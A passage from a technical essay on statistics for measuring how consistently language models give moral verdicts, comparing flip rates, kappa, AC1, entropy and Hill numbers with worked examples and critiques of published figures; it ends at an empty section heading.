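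The published counts show why kappa is low. One evaluator chose "individual" for all 57 trials, while the other two chose "community" four and six times. All three agreed on 48 trials, so the ten "community" labels fell on the other nine, and the two evaluators both chose "community" on only one trial. When one evaluator chose "community", a randomly selected second evaluator agreed 10% of the time. The AC1 of 0.881 does not reveal that the evaluators were reliable on the common label but very unreliable on the rare one.

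Defenders of kappa argue that data without variation cannot show reliability. Krippendorff counts observers as unreliable if they assign values as though drawing them at random from the pool. Xie quotes a similar argument by Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda. They write that a kappa of zero means either that the raters failed to detect differences between patients or that there were few differences to detect, and that this is "not a flaw in kappa". Xie is unconvinced, arguing that qualified raters who agree on 90% of cases should get some credit.

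To test these positions, suppose a model ignores the dilemma and, like a weighted coin, answers "not wrong" with a probability of 95%. With many answers, its kappa is zero, its Brennan–Prediger coefficient is 0.81 and its AC1 is 0.90. The last two are slightly higher than C's. They reasonably describe how often the model repeats itself, but they are not evidence that it has considered the question.

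Part of the disagreement is about what "reliability" means. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, argues that these coefficients indicate agreement between coders and calls his narrower definition arbitrary. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about the paradoxes of kappa and alpha have grown since 2013.

### Skew from the dilemmas or from the model

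Zec and colleagues distinguish skew that arises because a category is common among the cases from skew that arises because raters are inclined to choose it. They suspect that the second kind affected their evaluators' classifications of trial designs, because the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual "parallel" one. AC1 for these classifications was 0.781, while kappa was 0.230. If their explanation is right, AC1 was fairly high even though some of the agreement came from the evaluators' shared lack of expertise.

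Model C's ten dilemmas may all describe harmless acts, or the model may answer "not wrong" to almost anything. Its flip rate and kappa can't distinguish between these explanations. One way to find out is to add a dilemma about a clearly wrong act, such as an unprovoked murder, and ask the model about it ten times.

| Score on eleven dilemmas | C always condemns the murder | C never condemns it |
|---|---|---|
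| Pairwise flip rate | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Only kappa clearly separates the two cases. The flip rate and Brennan–Prediger are the same in both, and AC1 is slightly higher for the model that never condemns murder. This supports Krippendorff's view that a test needs variation before it can show whether a model distinguishes between cases.

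However, it also supports the critics, because kappa rose from −0.05 to 0.61 when one dilemma was added, although C's answers to the first ten did not change. The original kappa was therefore poor evidence that C was inconsistent. Kraemer and colleagues themselves leave open whether a kappa of zero is the fault of the raters or the cases, so a researcher who reports it as inconsistency claims more than they do.

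Base rates can depend on the model's instructions as well as the dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 38.2% of verdicts in their instruction tests put the narrator alone at fault when the models had to give a verdict first. When they removed the instructions, this fell to 9.2% for the same posts, and many more responses gave no verdict. The chance agreement used to calculate kappa would therefore change with the instructions.

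### Flip rates by verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report how often each original verdict flipped after the content changes:

| Original verdict | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Other party at fault | 8.9% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| No one at fault | 54.0% |

The paper also gives a rate of 30.2% for "no one at fault" when discussing a single example, but 54.0% is almost certainly the intended figure. The paper calls this the most fragile verdict, which would be false at 30.2%, and its statement that shared verdicts flip 2.7 times as often as verdicts blaming one side is correct only with 54.0%.

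Even so, the four rates do not fit the overall flip rate of 12.4%. "Other party at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts. If the rest flipped at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%. The 29.8% is also doubtful. The paper reports flip rates of 42.3% for changes of point of view and about 9% for other changes, and only two of the eleven changes were of point of view, so the average should be about 15%. The ranking of the verdicts by flip rate is probably more trustworthy than the exact rates. In the instruction tests, "other party at fault" was again the most stable verdict, changing 40.5% of the time across four sets of instructions, compared with about 80% for each of the others.

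Base rates alone would produce some of this pattern. Suppose an edit makes a model discard some of its verdicts and draw new ones at random from the pool. A new verdict differs from the old one with probability $1-p_j$, which is 44% for a verdict with a base rate of 55.6% and 95% for one with a base rate of 5%. Rare verdicts would therefore flip about twice as often. The published rates differ by a factor of six, so the posts with rare verdicts are probably also more borderline.

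This makes overall flip rates sensitive to the mix of dilemmas. At the published rates, a collection with 80% "other party at fault" posts and 20% "no one at fault" posts would have a flip rate of 18%. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 45%, even if the model treated each kind of post the same as before. Flip rates therefore depend on base rates, as kappa does, even though they don't correct for chance.

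### Balanced samples

Researchers can reduce skew by choosing dilemmas so that the verdicts are equally common, as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did for their instruction tests. They used 1,200 posts, 25 for each combination of twelve versions (the original and eleven alterations) and four verdicts. Agreement between the sets of instructions that asked for a fixed verdict was 67.6%, with a kappa of 0.55.

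These two figures imply a chance agreement of 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected from four equally common verdicts. The full collection is more skewed. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared different models on it, the highest agreement between two models was 77.3% and the highest kappa was 0.621. If both figures belong to the same pair, chance agreement was 0.40. At that level, 67.6% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.46.

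That calculation unrealistically holds agreement fixed while changing the base rates. "Other party at fault" verdicts are the most stable, and they make up a smaller share of the balanced sample than of the full collection, so agreement on the full collection would probably be higher than 67.6%. It would have to reach 73% for kappa to stay at 0.55. Balancing the sample probably lowers both observed agreement and chance agreement, so its net effect on kappa is unclear.

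The sample was also balanced only for GPT-4.1, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sorted the posts by that model's verdict on its first run, and the other models did not always agree with it. Some of GPT-4.1's rare verdicts on that run will have been flukes that it would not repeat, and oversampling rare verdicts also oversamples these flukes. This could make GPT-4.1 look less consistent than it would in a random sample, though probably not by much, since its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts.

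### High agreement with low coefficients

The same study contains a clear example of the first paradox, from the two reviewers' check of 100 altered posts. They answered several yes-or-no questions about each post.

| Check | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | "Yes" from each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target feature changed | 98% | 0.00 | 100, 98 |
| Text coherent | 96% | 0.32 | 99, 95 |
| Passed overall | 94% | −0.02 | 99, 95 |
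| Unintended changes | 75% | −0.04 | 19, 8 |

On the first check, one reviewer answered "yes" every time. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so kappa is exactly zero however often the reviewers agree. In each of the next two rows, one reviewer rejected one post and the other rejected five. Kappa is 0.32 for coherence, where they rejected one post in common, and −0.02 on the overall check, where they rejected none in common, so a single post accounts for the difference.

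Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute all these low values to the kappa paradox, but the low kappa in the last row correctly reflects disagreement between the reviewers. One reviewer found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in eight, and only one post was on both lists. Two unrelated lists of those lengths would share 1.5 posts on average. The reviewers evidently meant different things by an unintended change.

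Their table also shows that software can give a value for an undefined coefficient. Both reviewers found that every post preserved the central conflict, which leaves kappa and alpha undefined, but the table has a dash for kappa and 1.00 for alpha. The average alpha is 0.24 over all five checks and 0.05 without that 1.00.

A large gap between agreement and kappa does not always come from skew. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human labels and found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels raising chance agreement, but balanced labels minimize it. With three equally common labels (either response or a tie), chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 instead of the reported 0.48.

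A more likely explanation is that the two scores cover different cases. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. If humans declared ties in 19% of comparisons and a judge never did, 85% agreement on the rest would give a kappa of about 0.48.

Norman and colleagues also describe an extreme skew on RewardBench, another test for judges. The standard setup always put the better response first, so the correct label was always "A" and every judge had a kappa of zero. After they randomized the order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

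Randomizing the order makes sense for judges, which have to identify the better response wherever it appears, but in a moral test it can produce a misleading kappa. Suppose "not wrong" is option A on half of model C's dilemmas and option B on the other half, with the order fixed across repeats. The two letters would be about equally common, so kappa would be about 0.80 if calculated from the letters but still −0.05 if calculated from the verdicts. The high value would reflect only C's ability to find the same option again.

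Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, report low alphas where one category dominates. Three models each labelled 1,126 arguments three times by the kind of reasoning used, such as inference or proof by contradiction. Alpha was lower for legal and everyday arguments, most of which the models labelled as inference. Soares de Lima and colleagues say that raw agreement was highest in these two genres, but they do not give the figures. Their alphas and label shares allow a rough estimate:

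| Genre | Labelled as inference | Alpha | Estimated pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.5% | 0.748 | 86% |
| Legal | 83.5% | 0.551 | 87% |
| Everyday | 93.9% | 0.582 | 95% |

The estimates use the most frequent label for each argument, which makes the labels look more uniform than they were. The true agreement is therefore probably somewhat lower. The estimates support the claim for everyday arguments, where agreement was high and skew lowered alpha. The estimates for legal and mathematical arguments are too close to separate, so it is uncertain whether the models agreed more often on the legal ones.

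## What many answer options and tied answers do to each score

A model that picks its verdicts uniformly at random disagrees with itself on half of all pairs when it has two options and on 80% when it has five. In general the rate is $1-1/k$ for $k$ options. The model is equally random in both tests, so pairwise flip rates from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable. Some of the other scores have the same problem:

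| Score for random answers | Two options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Majority-deviation rate (ten repeats) | 38% | 62% |
| True entropy | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| True normalised entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Fleiss' kappa | about 0 | about 0 |

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* uses chance baselines of 20% for five options and 14% for seven, which are too low for ten repeats. The majority-deviation rates also give better baselines. If answers were random, the most common answer would appear in an average of 38% of repeats with five options and 32% with seven. The observed medians of 63% to 84% are still well above these levels.

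An equally consistent model gets a higher kappa when a test has more options, because chance agreement is less likely. If 70% of pairs agree, kappa is 0.40 with two equally common verdicts and 0.63 with five.

An option that the model never uses has a base rate of zero, so it leaves kappa unchanged, but it changes the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which counts every listed option. A researcher could raise that coefficient from 0.40 to 0.63 by adding three verdicts that the model never gives.

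### Dividing by log K

Normalised entropy divides the entropy of a dilemma's answers by its maximum, $\log K$ for $K$ options. Unused options lower this score too. A 5 to 5 split between two verdicts has a normalised entropy of 1 when those are the only options and 0.43 when there are five.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used this measure with five verdicts and fifteen answers per post. The average scores were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A post scores 0.152 when one of its fifteen answers differs from the rest, which is close to DeepSeek's average. Their statistical model predicts that alterations flip 15% to 25% of verdicts on posts with a normalised entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. If the answers include only two verdicts, a score of 0.4 means a 10 to 5 split and is close to the two-verdict maximum of 0.43.

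Having few repeats also lowers measured normalised entropy. Three answers can cover at most three options, so with five options the score cannot exceed log 3/log 5, or 0.68. A model that picks among the five options uniformly at random has a true value of 1, but its score would average about 0.52 with three repeats and 0.91 with fifteen.

If every dilemma has the same options, dividing by $\log K$ cannot change the ranking of models, because it divides every model's entropy by the same number. The division matters when a researcher compares tests with different option lists or averages over dilemmas with different numbers of options. In those cases, it helps to report the entropy in bits as well.

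### Merging verdicts

Researchers often merge verdicts, for instance by counting "partly wrong" as "wrong". Merging can only lower a flip rate or leave it unchanged, since two answers that agreed before still agree afterwards. Kappa can move either way. Let $d_{ij}$ be the share of pairs of repeats in which one verdict is $i$ and the other $j$, and let $e_{ij}=2p_ip_j$ be the share expected by chance. Then

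$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} e_{ij}}$$

Merging two verdicts removes one term from the top and the matching term from the bottom. Kappa rises if that pair's ratio $d_{ij}/e_{ij}$ is above the overall ratio, that is, if the model confuses those two verdicts more than most, and falls if it is below. The overall ratio is a weighted average of the pairs' ratios, so with three or more verdicts, some merger will raise kappa and another will lower it unless all the ratios are equal. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) proves this for two raters, and *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extends it to several.

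The condition is simpler for the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. Merging two verdicts raises it if disagreements between them make up more than $1/(k-1)^2$ of all disagreements, which is one in sixteen for five verdicts. These form ten pairs, which account for a tenth of disagreements each on average, so at least one merger must raise the score. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) proves that such a merger always exists.

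The two invented models that illustrated the ordinal version of alpha, here called D and E, also show how much merging answer options can change the scores. D only softens its verdicts to "partly wrong". E always answers "partly wrong" on two dilemmas and switches between "wrong" and "not wrong" on the other eight. The second and third columns of numbers below show what happens when "partly wrong" counts as "wrong".

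| Score | D, three verdicts | D, merged | E, merged | E, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 0.356 | 0.178 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

E's normalised entropy rises from 0.43 to 0.68, although none of its disagreements has changed, because the divisor falls from log 3 to log 2. If a researcher instead merged "wrong" with "not wrong", which makes no moral sense, E's kappa would be a perfect 1. Researchers should therefore choose mergers for their meaning, before they see the scores.

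In the Reddit study, for example, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva grouped the verdicts by whether they blame the narrator. They put "narrator at fault" and "everyone at fault" in one group, and "other party at fault" and "no one at fault" in the other. For GPT-4.1, 72% of flips stayed within a group, compared with 22% for Qwen2.5-72B.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate, five verdicts | 11.7% | 13.0% |
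| Flips that leave the narrator's blame status unchanged | 72% | 22% |
| Approximate flip rate, two groups | 3.3% | 10.2% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do not report the first and last rows. The first is the average of their published rates, weighted by the number of changes of each kind (three surface edits, two changes of point of view and six persuasion cues). The last is that average multiplied by the share of flips that cross between groups. The two models have nearly the same flip rate on five verdicts, but Qwen changes its answer about three times as often on whether the narrator was to blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva connect this to Qwen's rare use of the shared verdicts. The first row is the one needed to study how models divide blame, but someone asking a model whether they behaved badly would probably care more about the last.

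Merging can also make the classification of answers more reliable. Two people who sorted free-text responses into the five verdicts agreed on 66.1%, with a kappa of 0.57. With the verdicts merged into two groups, they agreed on 88.7%, with a kappa of 0.76, so two thirds of their original disagreements were between verdicts in the same group. Kappa between the people and the model that classified the responses rose from 0.35–0.45 to 0.79–0.90.

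### Verdicts with an order

Flip rates, Fleiss' kappa and entropy ignore any order among the verdicts. Researchers can account for that order by using Krippendorff's alpha with a distance function, or weighted kappa. In weighted kappa, the penalty for a disagreement grows with the number of steps between the verdicts (linear weights) or with the square of that number (quadratic weights).

Three ordered verdicts have two boundaries, and each boundary gives one way of merging the verdicts into two groups. Linear weights count the steps between two verdicts, which is the number of boundaries between them. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, shows that linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of the kappas from these merged tables, so using it avoids having to choose one boundary. The same is true with pooled base rates. For models D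 and E, both boundaries give the same kappa, so their linearly weighted kappas are 0.63 and 0.26, the same as after merging.

Quadratic weights widen the gap, giving 0.78 for D and 0.11 for E. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, two annotators rated legal issues on several ordered scales, and their kappas also depended on the weights. For how general an issue was, kappa was 0.40 with linear weights and 0.48 with quadratic weights. For the quality of the legal language, it was 0.64 and 0.74. Readers therefore need to know which weights were used, just as they need to know alpha's distance function.

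An ordered scale can show that most disagreements are mild. Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians label whether each recommendation in their clinical dilemmas promoted, violated or was neutral towards a value such as patient autonomy. The physicians agreed on only 59.0% of the labels, but in 83% of the disagreements one of the labels was "neutral". Direct contradictions therefore made up about 7% of all comparisons.

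The Reddit verdicts have no natural order, but four of them answer two yes-or-no questions, whether the narrator is at fault and whether the other party is. A researcher could define the distance between two of these verdicts as the number of answers that differ. Moving from "narrator at fault" to "everyone at fault" would then count as one step, and moving to "other party at fault" as two. Krippendorff's alpha can use such a distance, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not calculate it.

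### Tied answers

A dilemma has a tied answer when two or more verdicts share the highest count. Dropping model B's four tied dilemmas lowers its majority-deviation rate from 0.20 to 0. If the researcher keeps them, the choice of tie-break doesn't change the rate, because half the answers deviate from either verdict. It would change the count of flips in each direction, though. If ties were always resolved as "wrong", every deviation on those dilemmas would look like a move towards "not wrong".

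The pairwise flip rate, kappa and entropy can be calculated without a majority verdict, so they need no tie rule. However, removing tied dilemmas from the whole table changes these scores too, because it removes the dilemmas on which a model is least consistent. Model B's kappa would rise from 0.56 to 1, and its average entropy would fall from 0.40 bits to zero.

Published studies handle ties differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva dropped posts on which all three runs differed, and Chandak and colleagues excluded cases on which ten runs split evenly. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), which collected people's choices in moral dilemmas, instead flagged tied cases for further review.

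The rule covered 40 of the 2,939 posts, so its effect on the Reddit results is probably small. But it is unclear how the exclusion worked. Four models judging eleven altered versions of every post would produce 129,316 verdicts, and the published total is only 160 lower. Excluding 40 posts entirely would have removed 1,760 verdicts.

An odd number of repeats prevents ties only when there are two options. With three or more, three repeats can all differ, and five can split 2 to 2 to 1. If a model gives two verdicts 45% of the time each and a third 10% of the time, five repeats will produce a tie about 18% of the time. Even with two options, one refusal in three repeats leaves two usable answers, which may tie.

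### Neutral answers

"Tie" can also mean an answer option, such as "both equally" or "neither". A researcher can count this answer as a category of its own, as half a vote for each side, or as missing. With an ordered scale, it can instead sit midway between the two sides, so that it disagrees by half with either of them and not at all with another neutral answer. The pairwise flip rate depends heavily on the choice:

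| Ten answers | Own category | Half a vote each way | Midway | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 neutral | 0 | 0.556 | 0 | no data |
| 6 "wrong", 4 neutral | 0.533 | 0.356 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 4 "wrong", 4 "not wrong", 2 neutral | 0.711 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.571 |

If a tied answer counts as half a vote for each side, a model that says "both equally" every time gets the same score as one that picks a side at random, although it has never contradicted itself. Treating the neutral answer as a midpoint avoids this, but makes sense only if the answer is a judgment that the two sides are about equal, which "I can't tell" is not.

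Neutral answers can also be right or wrong in their own way. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied model judges that compare two answers to a factual question and may declare a tie. In each pair, one answer carried citations or source labels, and the researchers gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore them. They distinguish three kinds of tie:

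- **Correct ties** occur when the two answers have the same content and differ only in presentation.
- **Calibrated ties** occur when the difference is so slight that people also see a tie. On 100 such pairs, human annotators declared a tie on 96%, and the three commercial judges declared ties 96% to 100% of the time under moderately strict instructions.
- **Resolution-destroying ties** occur when one answer really is better. The researchers tested this with 100 pairs in which one answer left out or weakened a necessary step. Both annotators preferred the complete answer on 91 of them.

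Under the second-strictest instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie on 42 of these last 100 pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 33. The annotators had also called a tie on only about five of the pairs that each judge declared tied.

The results also suggest that the judges were inconsistent about when to declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Claude declared a tie in 57 of its 200 decisions (28.5%). If the 42 pairs are those with a tie in at least one order, Claude declared a tie in both orders for 15 pairs and in only one order for 27. Those 27 pairs would be flips if ties counted as a category, but dropping ties would leave no flips, because Claude chose the better answer every time it chose one.

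Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer in only 2.0% of decisions and declared a tie in almost all the rest. Its flip rate would be very low, but it had stopped distinguishing between the answers. Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by first removing the citations from both answers and then asking for a judgment. A calibrated neutral answer is harder to tell from an evasive one in moral dilemmas, but researchers could at least check whether a model answers "both equally" where most people see a clear difference.

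### Refusals and missing answers

A refusal, unlike a neutral verdict, gives no judgment about the dilemma. Scherrer and colleagues tried to prevent refusals by telling models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. They excluded the remaining invalid answers and counted a question form with no valid answers as a 50/50 split.

This rule can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose a model always chooses the first action under five question forms and always refuses under the sixth. Its pooled probability for the first action is 5.5/6, or 92%, which gives a marginal entropy of 0.41 bits. Its question-form consistency falls from 1 to 0.75, although it never chooses the second action. A model that refuses under all six forms gets the same scores as one that chooses either action with equal probability.

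The rule also makes the entropy jump when a single answer becomes a refusal. If a model refuses nine times out of ten under one form and answers once, that one answer determines the probability, so the entropy is zero. If it refuses all ten times, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. Requiring a minimum number of valid answers would prevent a single answer from determining the probability. Huang, who excluded refusals and noncommittal answers, checked that every dilemma still had at least six usable verdicts from twelve wordings.

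When refusals are rare, the rule hardly matters. Chandak and colleagues found nine refusals in 6,000 answers. They removed these before applying their 90% standard, then compared the results with two other rules, using ten of their models and a second prompt that no longer required a choice:

| Rule for a consistent case | Choice required | Choice not required |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of remaining answers agree | 80% | 77% |
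| At least nine of all ten answers agree | 80% | 76% |
| 90% agree, leaving out cases with any refusal | 79.8% | 78.4% |

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), another study of moral judgment, excluded answers that its parser could not classify, which were less than 2% of answers in every condition. When a small share $m$ of answers is missing, about $2m$ of all pairs include at least one missing answer, so excluding 2% can shift a pairwise flip rate by at most about four percentage points.

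In the Reddit study, 21.0% of responses to the unaltered posts gave no verdict when van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions, compared with 0.2% when the model explained itself first and 2.0% when the instructions were in the system prompt. The published flip rate of 55.0% counts "no verdict" as a category. If almost none of the original verdicts was "no verdict", about 84 of the 220 flips among 400 responses were changes to it. Dropping those responses leaves 136 flips out of 316, or 43%. Some of the "no verdict" labels were probably classification errors, since the classifier gave that label to 40% of responses in a validation sample, while human annotators gave it to 15% to 19%.

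An overall refusal rate can hide large differences between models. In the clinical study, seven of the nine refusals came from one model, GLM 4.6, and nine of the twelve models never refused. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports refused and invalid answers separately for each model, so readers can check whether one model's consistency score is based on fewer answers than the other models' scores.

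## Why two scores can rank the same models differently

The pairwise flip rate ranks model C as the most consistent, followed by A and then B. Entropy also ranks C first but puts B ahead of A, and Fleiss' kappa ranks C last. These reversals occur because the scores differ in their curve, meaning how much each additional dissenting answer adds to the score, and in whether they adjust for base rates.

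Kappa is one minus the flip rate divided by the flip rate that the base rates alone would produce. The same correction works for entropy, with the average entropy of a dilemma divided by the entropy of the pool:

$$U=1-\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H_i}{-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j}$$

Subtracting the average entropy of a dilemma from the pool's entropy gives the *mutual information* between dilemma and verdict, which is the number of bits we learn about the verdict from knowing the dilemma. Corrected entropy is the mutual information divided by the pool's entropy. It is 1 if the dilemma determines the verdict and 0 if the verdicts split in the same proportions on every dilemma.

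| Score | A | B | C | Most to least consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.100 | C, A, B |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.235 | C, B, A |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.05 | A, B, C |
| Corrected entropy | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.18 | B, A, C |

Switching from the flip rate's curve to entropy's reverses the order of models A and B, with or without a correction for base rates. The correction moves model C from first place to last on either curve but doesn't change the order of A and B.

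### Many stray answers or a few even splits

Suppose a model has two possible verdicts on a dilemma and gives the less common one with probability $q$. Its flip rate is $2q(1-q)$, a quadratic curve with a slope of 2 at $q=0$. The entropy curve is logarithmic and vertical at $q=0$, so entropy gives extra weight to the first few minority answers.

One way to compare the scores is to ask how many dilemmas with a 9 to 1 split add as much as one dilemma with a 5 to 5 split:

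| Score | 9 to 1 splits that equal one 5 to 5 split |
|---|---|
| Non-unanimity rate | 1 |
| Entropy | 2.1 |
| Pairwise flip rate | 2.8 |
| Majority-deviation rate | 5 |

A has ten 9 to 1 splits and B has four even splits. The ratio of these counts, 2.5, lies between the values for entropy and the pairwise flip rate. B would be the more consistent model on both scores if it had three even splits, and A would be if B had five.

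The two scores disagree over a wider range when dissent is rarer. If a model dissents in one of every hundred answers to a dilemma, 12 such dilemmas count as much as one evenly split dilemma under entropy, and 25 do under the flip rate. Rankings therefore reverse most easily among models that seldom contradict themselves, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues.

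A published flip rate also limits the possible entropy. With two verdicts and many repeats, average entropy in bits is at least twice the flip rate. It equals that minimum when all of a model's inconsistency comes from even splits, and it is highest when every dilemma splits in the same proportion. A model with a flip rate of 5% must therefore have an average entropy between 0.10 and 0.17 bits. Any model with a flip rate above 8.6% has an average entropy above 0.17 bits, so it is less consistent than the first model on both scores. In such cases, a reader can rule out a reversal from the flip rates alone.

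### A reversal on one dilemma

If there are only two possible verdicts, the flip rate and entropy rank models the same way on any single dilemma. Both rise as the split between verdicts becomes more even, so the model with the larger majority scores as more consistent on both. The rankings can differ only when the scores are averages over several dilemmas.

When a dilemma allows more than two verdicts, flip rate and entropy can rank two models differently on that dilemma alone. Suppose one model's ten answers split 7–1–1–1 over four verdicts and another's split 5–5 over two. The first model has the lower flip rate (0.533 against 0.556) but the higher entropy (1.36 bits against 1.00). It gives one verdict most of the time, but its other three answers all differ, whereas the second model divides its answers evenly between two verdicts. Which model is less consistent depends on what the researcher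 cares about.

Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the diversity of two habitats, with species in place of verdicts. In 1973 Mark Hill showed that several of their indices belong to one family. If $p_j$ is the share of individuals that belong to species $j$, the *Hill number* of order $q$ (here a setting chosen by the researcher, not a probability) is

$$D_q=\left(\sum_j p_j^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

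Each Hill number is an effective number of species. A habitat with a value of 2 is as diverse, by that measure, as one with two equally common species. As *Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles* (2023) explains, order 0 counts the species, order 1 (taken as a limit) is the exponential of Shannon entropy, and order 2 comes from the Gini–Simpson index. That index is the chance that two randomly drawn individuals belong to different species. For verdicts, it is the flip rate, apart from the small correction for drawing the same answer twice. *On Measures of Dissimilarity on the Majorization Simplex* (2026) lists coral reefs, butterflies and sponge microbes among what ecologists have compared with Hill numbers.

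| Order | Corresponding score | 7–1–1–1 | 5–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of different verdicts | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | Entropy | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Pairwise flip rate | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| Infinity | Majority-deviation rate | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Hill numbers of higher order give less weight to rare categories. In an example from *Beyond species-area curves* (2026), a species with one individual out of nine adds 1 to the number of species but only about 0.01 to the sum of squared proportions that determines the order-2 number. A Hill number therefore never rises as its order increases, and it stays constant only when all the species present are equally common. Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives the general result.

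The 5–5 split stays at 2.00 at every order, while the 7–1–1–1 split falls from 4.00 to 1.43 as the order increases, passing 2.00 at an order of about 1.8. Ecologists often plot this whole curve and call it a diversity profile. If the profiles of two habitats cross, which habitat is more diverse depends on the order. A researcher could plot the same profile for a model's verdicts on a dilemma, though with ten repeats the left end of the curve would depend heavily on one or two stray answers.

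### When the raw scores must agree

Some comparisons between models come out the same on every score that doesn't use base rates. These can be found by ordering each model's verdicts on a dilemma from most to least common and adding up their shares from the top. If the first model's running total is at least as high as the second's at every step, the first model's split *majorises* the second's. The statisticians Ganapati Patil and Charles Taillie used this comparison in 1982 to define when one ecological community is intrinsically more diverse than another.

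The running totals are 7, 8, 9 and 10 for the 7–1–1–1 split, and 5, 10, 10 and 10 for the 5–5 split. The first split has the higher total after one verdict but the lower total after two, so neither majorises the other. With only two verdicts, one split always majorises the other unless they are equally lopsided.

A measure is *Schur-concave* if it never ranks the majorising split as the more diverse one. *Diversity in Choice as Majorization* (2024), a study of policies meant to increase diversity, notes that the Gini–Simpson index, Shannon entropy and the Rényi entropies (the logarithms of the Hill numbers) all have this property. The majority-deviation and non-unanimity rates have it too. If one model's split majorises the other's on every dilemma, none of these scores can rank it as the less consistent model.

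The condition is stricter than it needs to be. An average ignores which dilemma each value came from, so it is enough to list each model's dilemmas from least to most consistent and compare the two lists position by position. The dissenting answers in the running example, listed this way, are:

- **A:** 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- **B:** 5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
- **C:** 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

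C never has more dissenting answers than A at the same position, so it is more consistent than A on all the raw scores. B and C can't be ranked this way, because C has fewer dissenting answers than B in the first four positions but more in the fifth. The scores rank them differently, with C lower on flip rate and entropy and B lower on non-unanimity rate.

The number of repeats can also rule out a reversal. With three repeats and two possible verdicts, every dilemma is either unanimous or split 2 to 1. The flip rate, majority-deviation rate and entropy are then fixed multiples of the non-unanimity rate, so they must rank the models identically. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the ranking is robust.

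### When the correction changes the order

Majorisation does not guarantee that two scores will rank models the same way if one of them corrects for base rates. For example, C is more consistent than A on every raw score but less consistent on both corrected scores.

For kappa, the exact condition is simple. If model $X$ has a lower flip rate than model $Y$, it nevertheless has the lower kappa when

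$$\frac{F_X}{F_Y}>\frac{F_{\text{chance},X}}{F_{\text{chance},Y}}$$

C flips half as often as A, but its base rates would produce only 19% as many flips by chance as A's would, so kappa ranks C below A. If C's flip rate stayed at half of A's, kappa would rank C below A whenever C's rarer verdict made up less than about 15% of its answers. Entropy has an equivalent condition, with the pool's entropy in place of the chance flip rate.

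C's corrected entropy of 0.18 is the lowest value possible with five "wrong" verdicts in this table, so it isn't evidence that C's verdicts depend even slightly on the dilemma, although it looks better than C's kappa of −0.05. If C's hundred verdicts were shuffled at random among the dilemmas, corrected entropy would average 0.25, because some rows would get more "wrong" verdicts than others by luck. For A and B, the average after shuffling is 0.07.

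Dividing by the average entropy of the shuffled tables instead of the entropy of the pool fixes this, and gives 0.50 for A, 0.57 for B and −0.09 for C. The order is unchanged, but C now scores slightly worse than chance, as it does on kappa. Krippendorff's alpha already includes this adjustment, because its expected disagreement equals the average flip rate of the shuffled tables. For corrected entropy, the adjustment matters most when there are few repeats or very skewed base rates.

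### Reversals in published results

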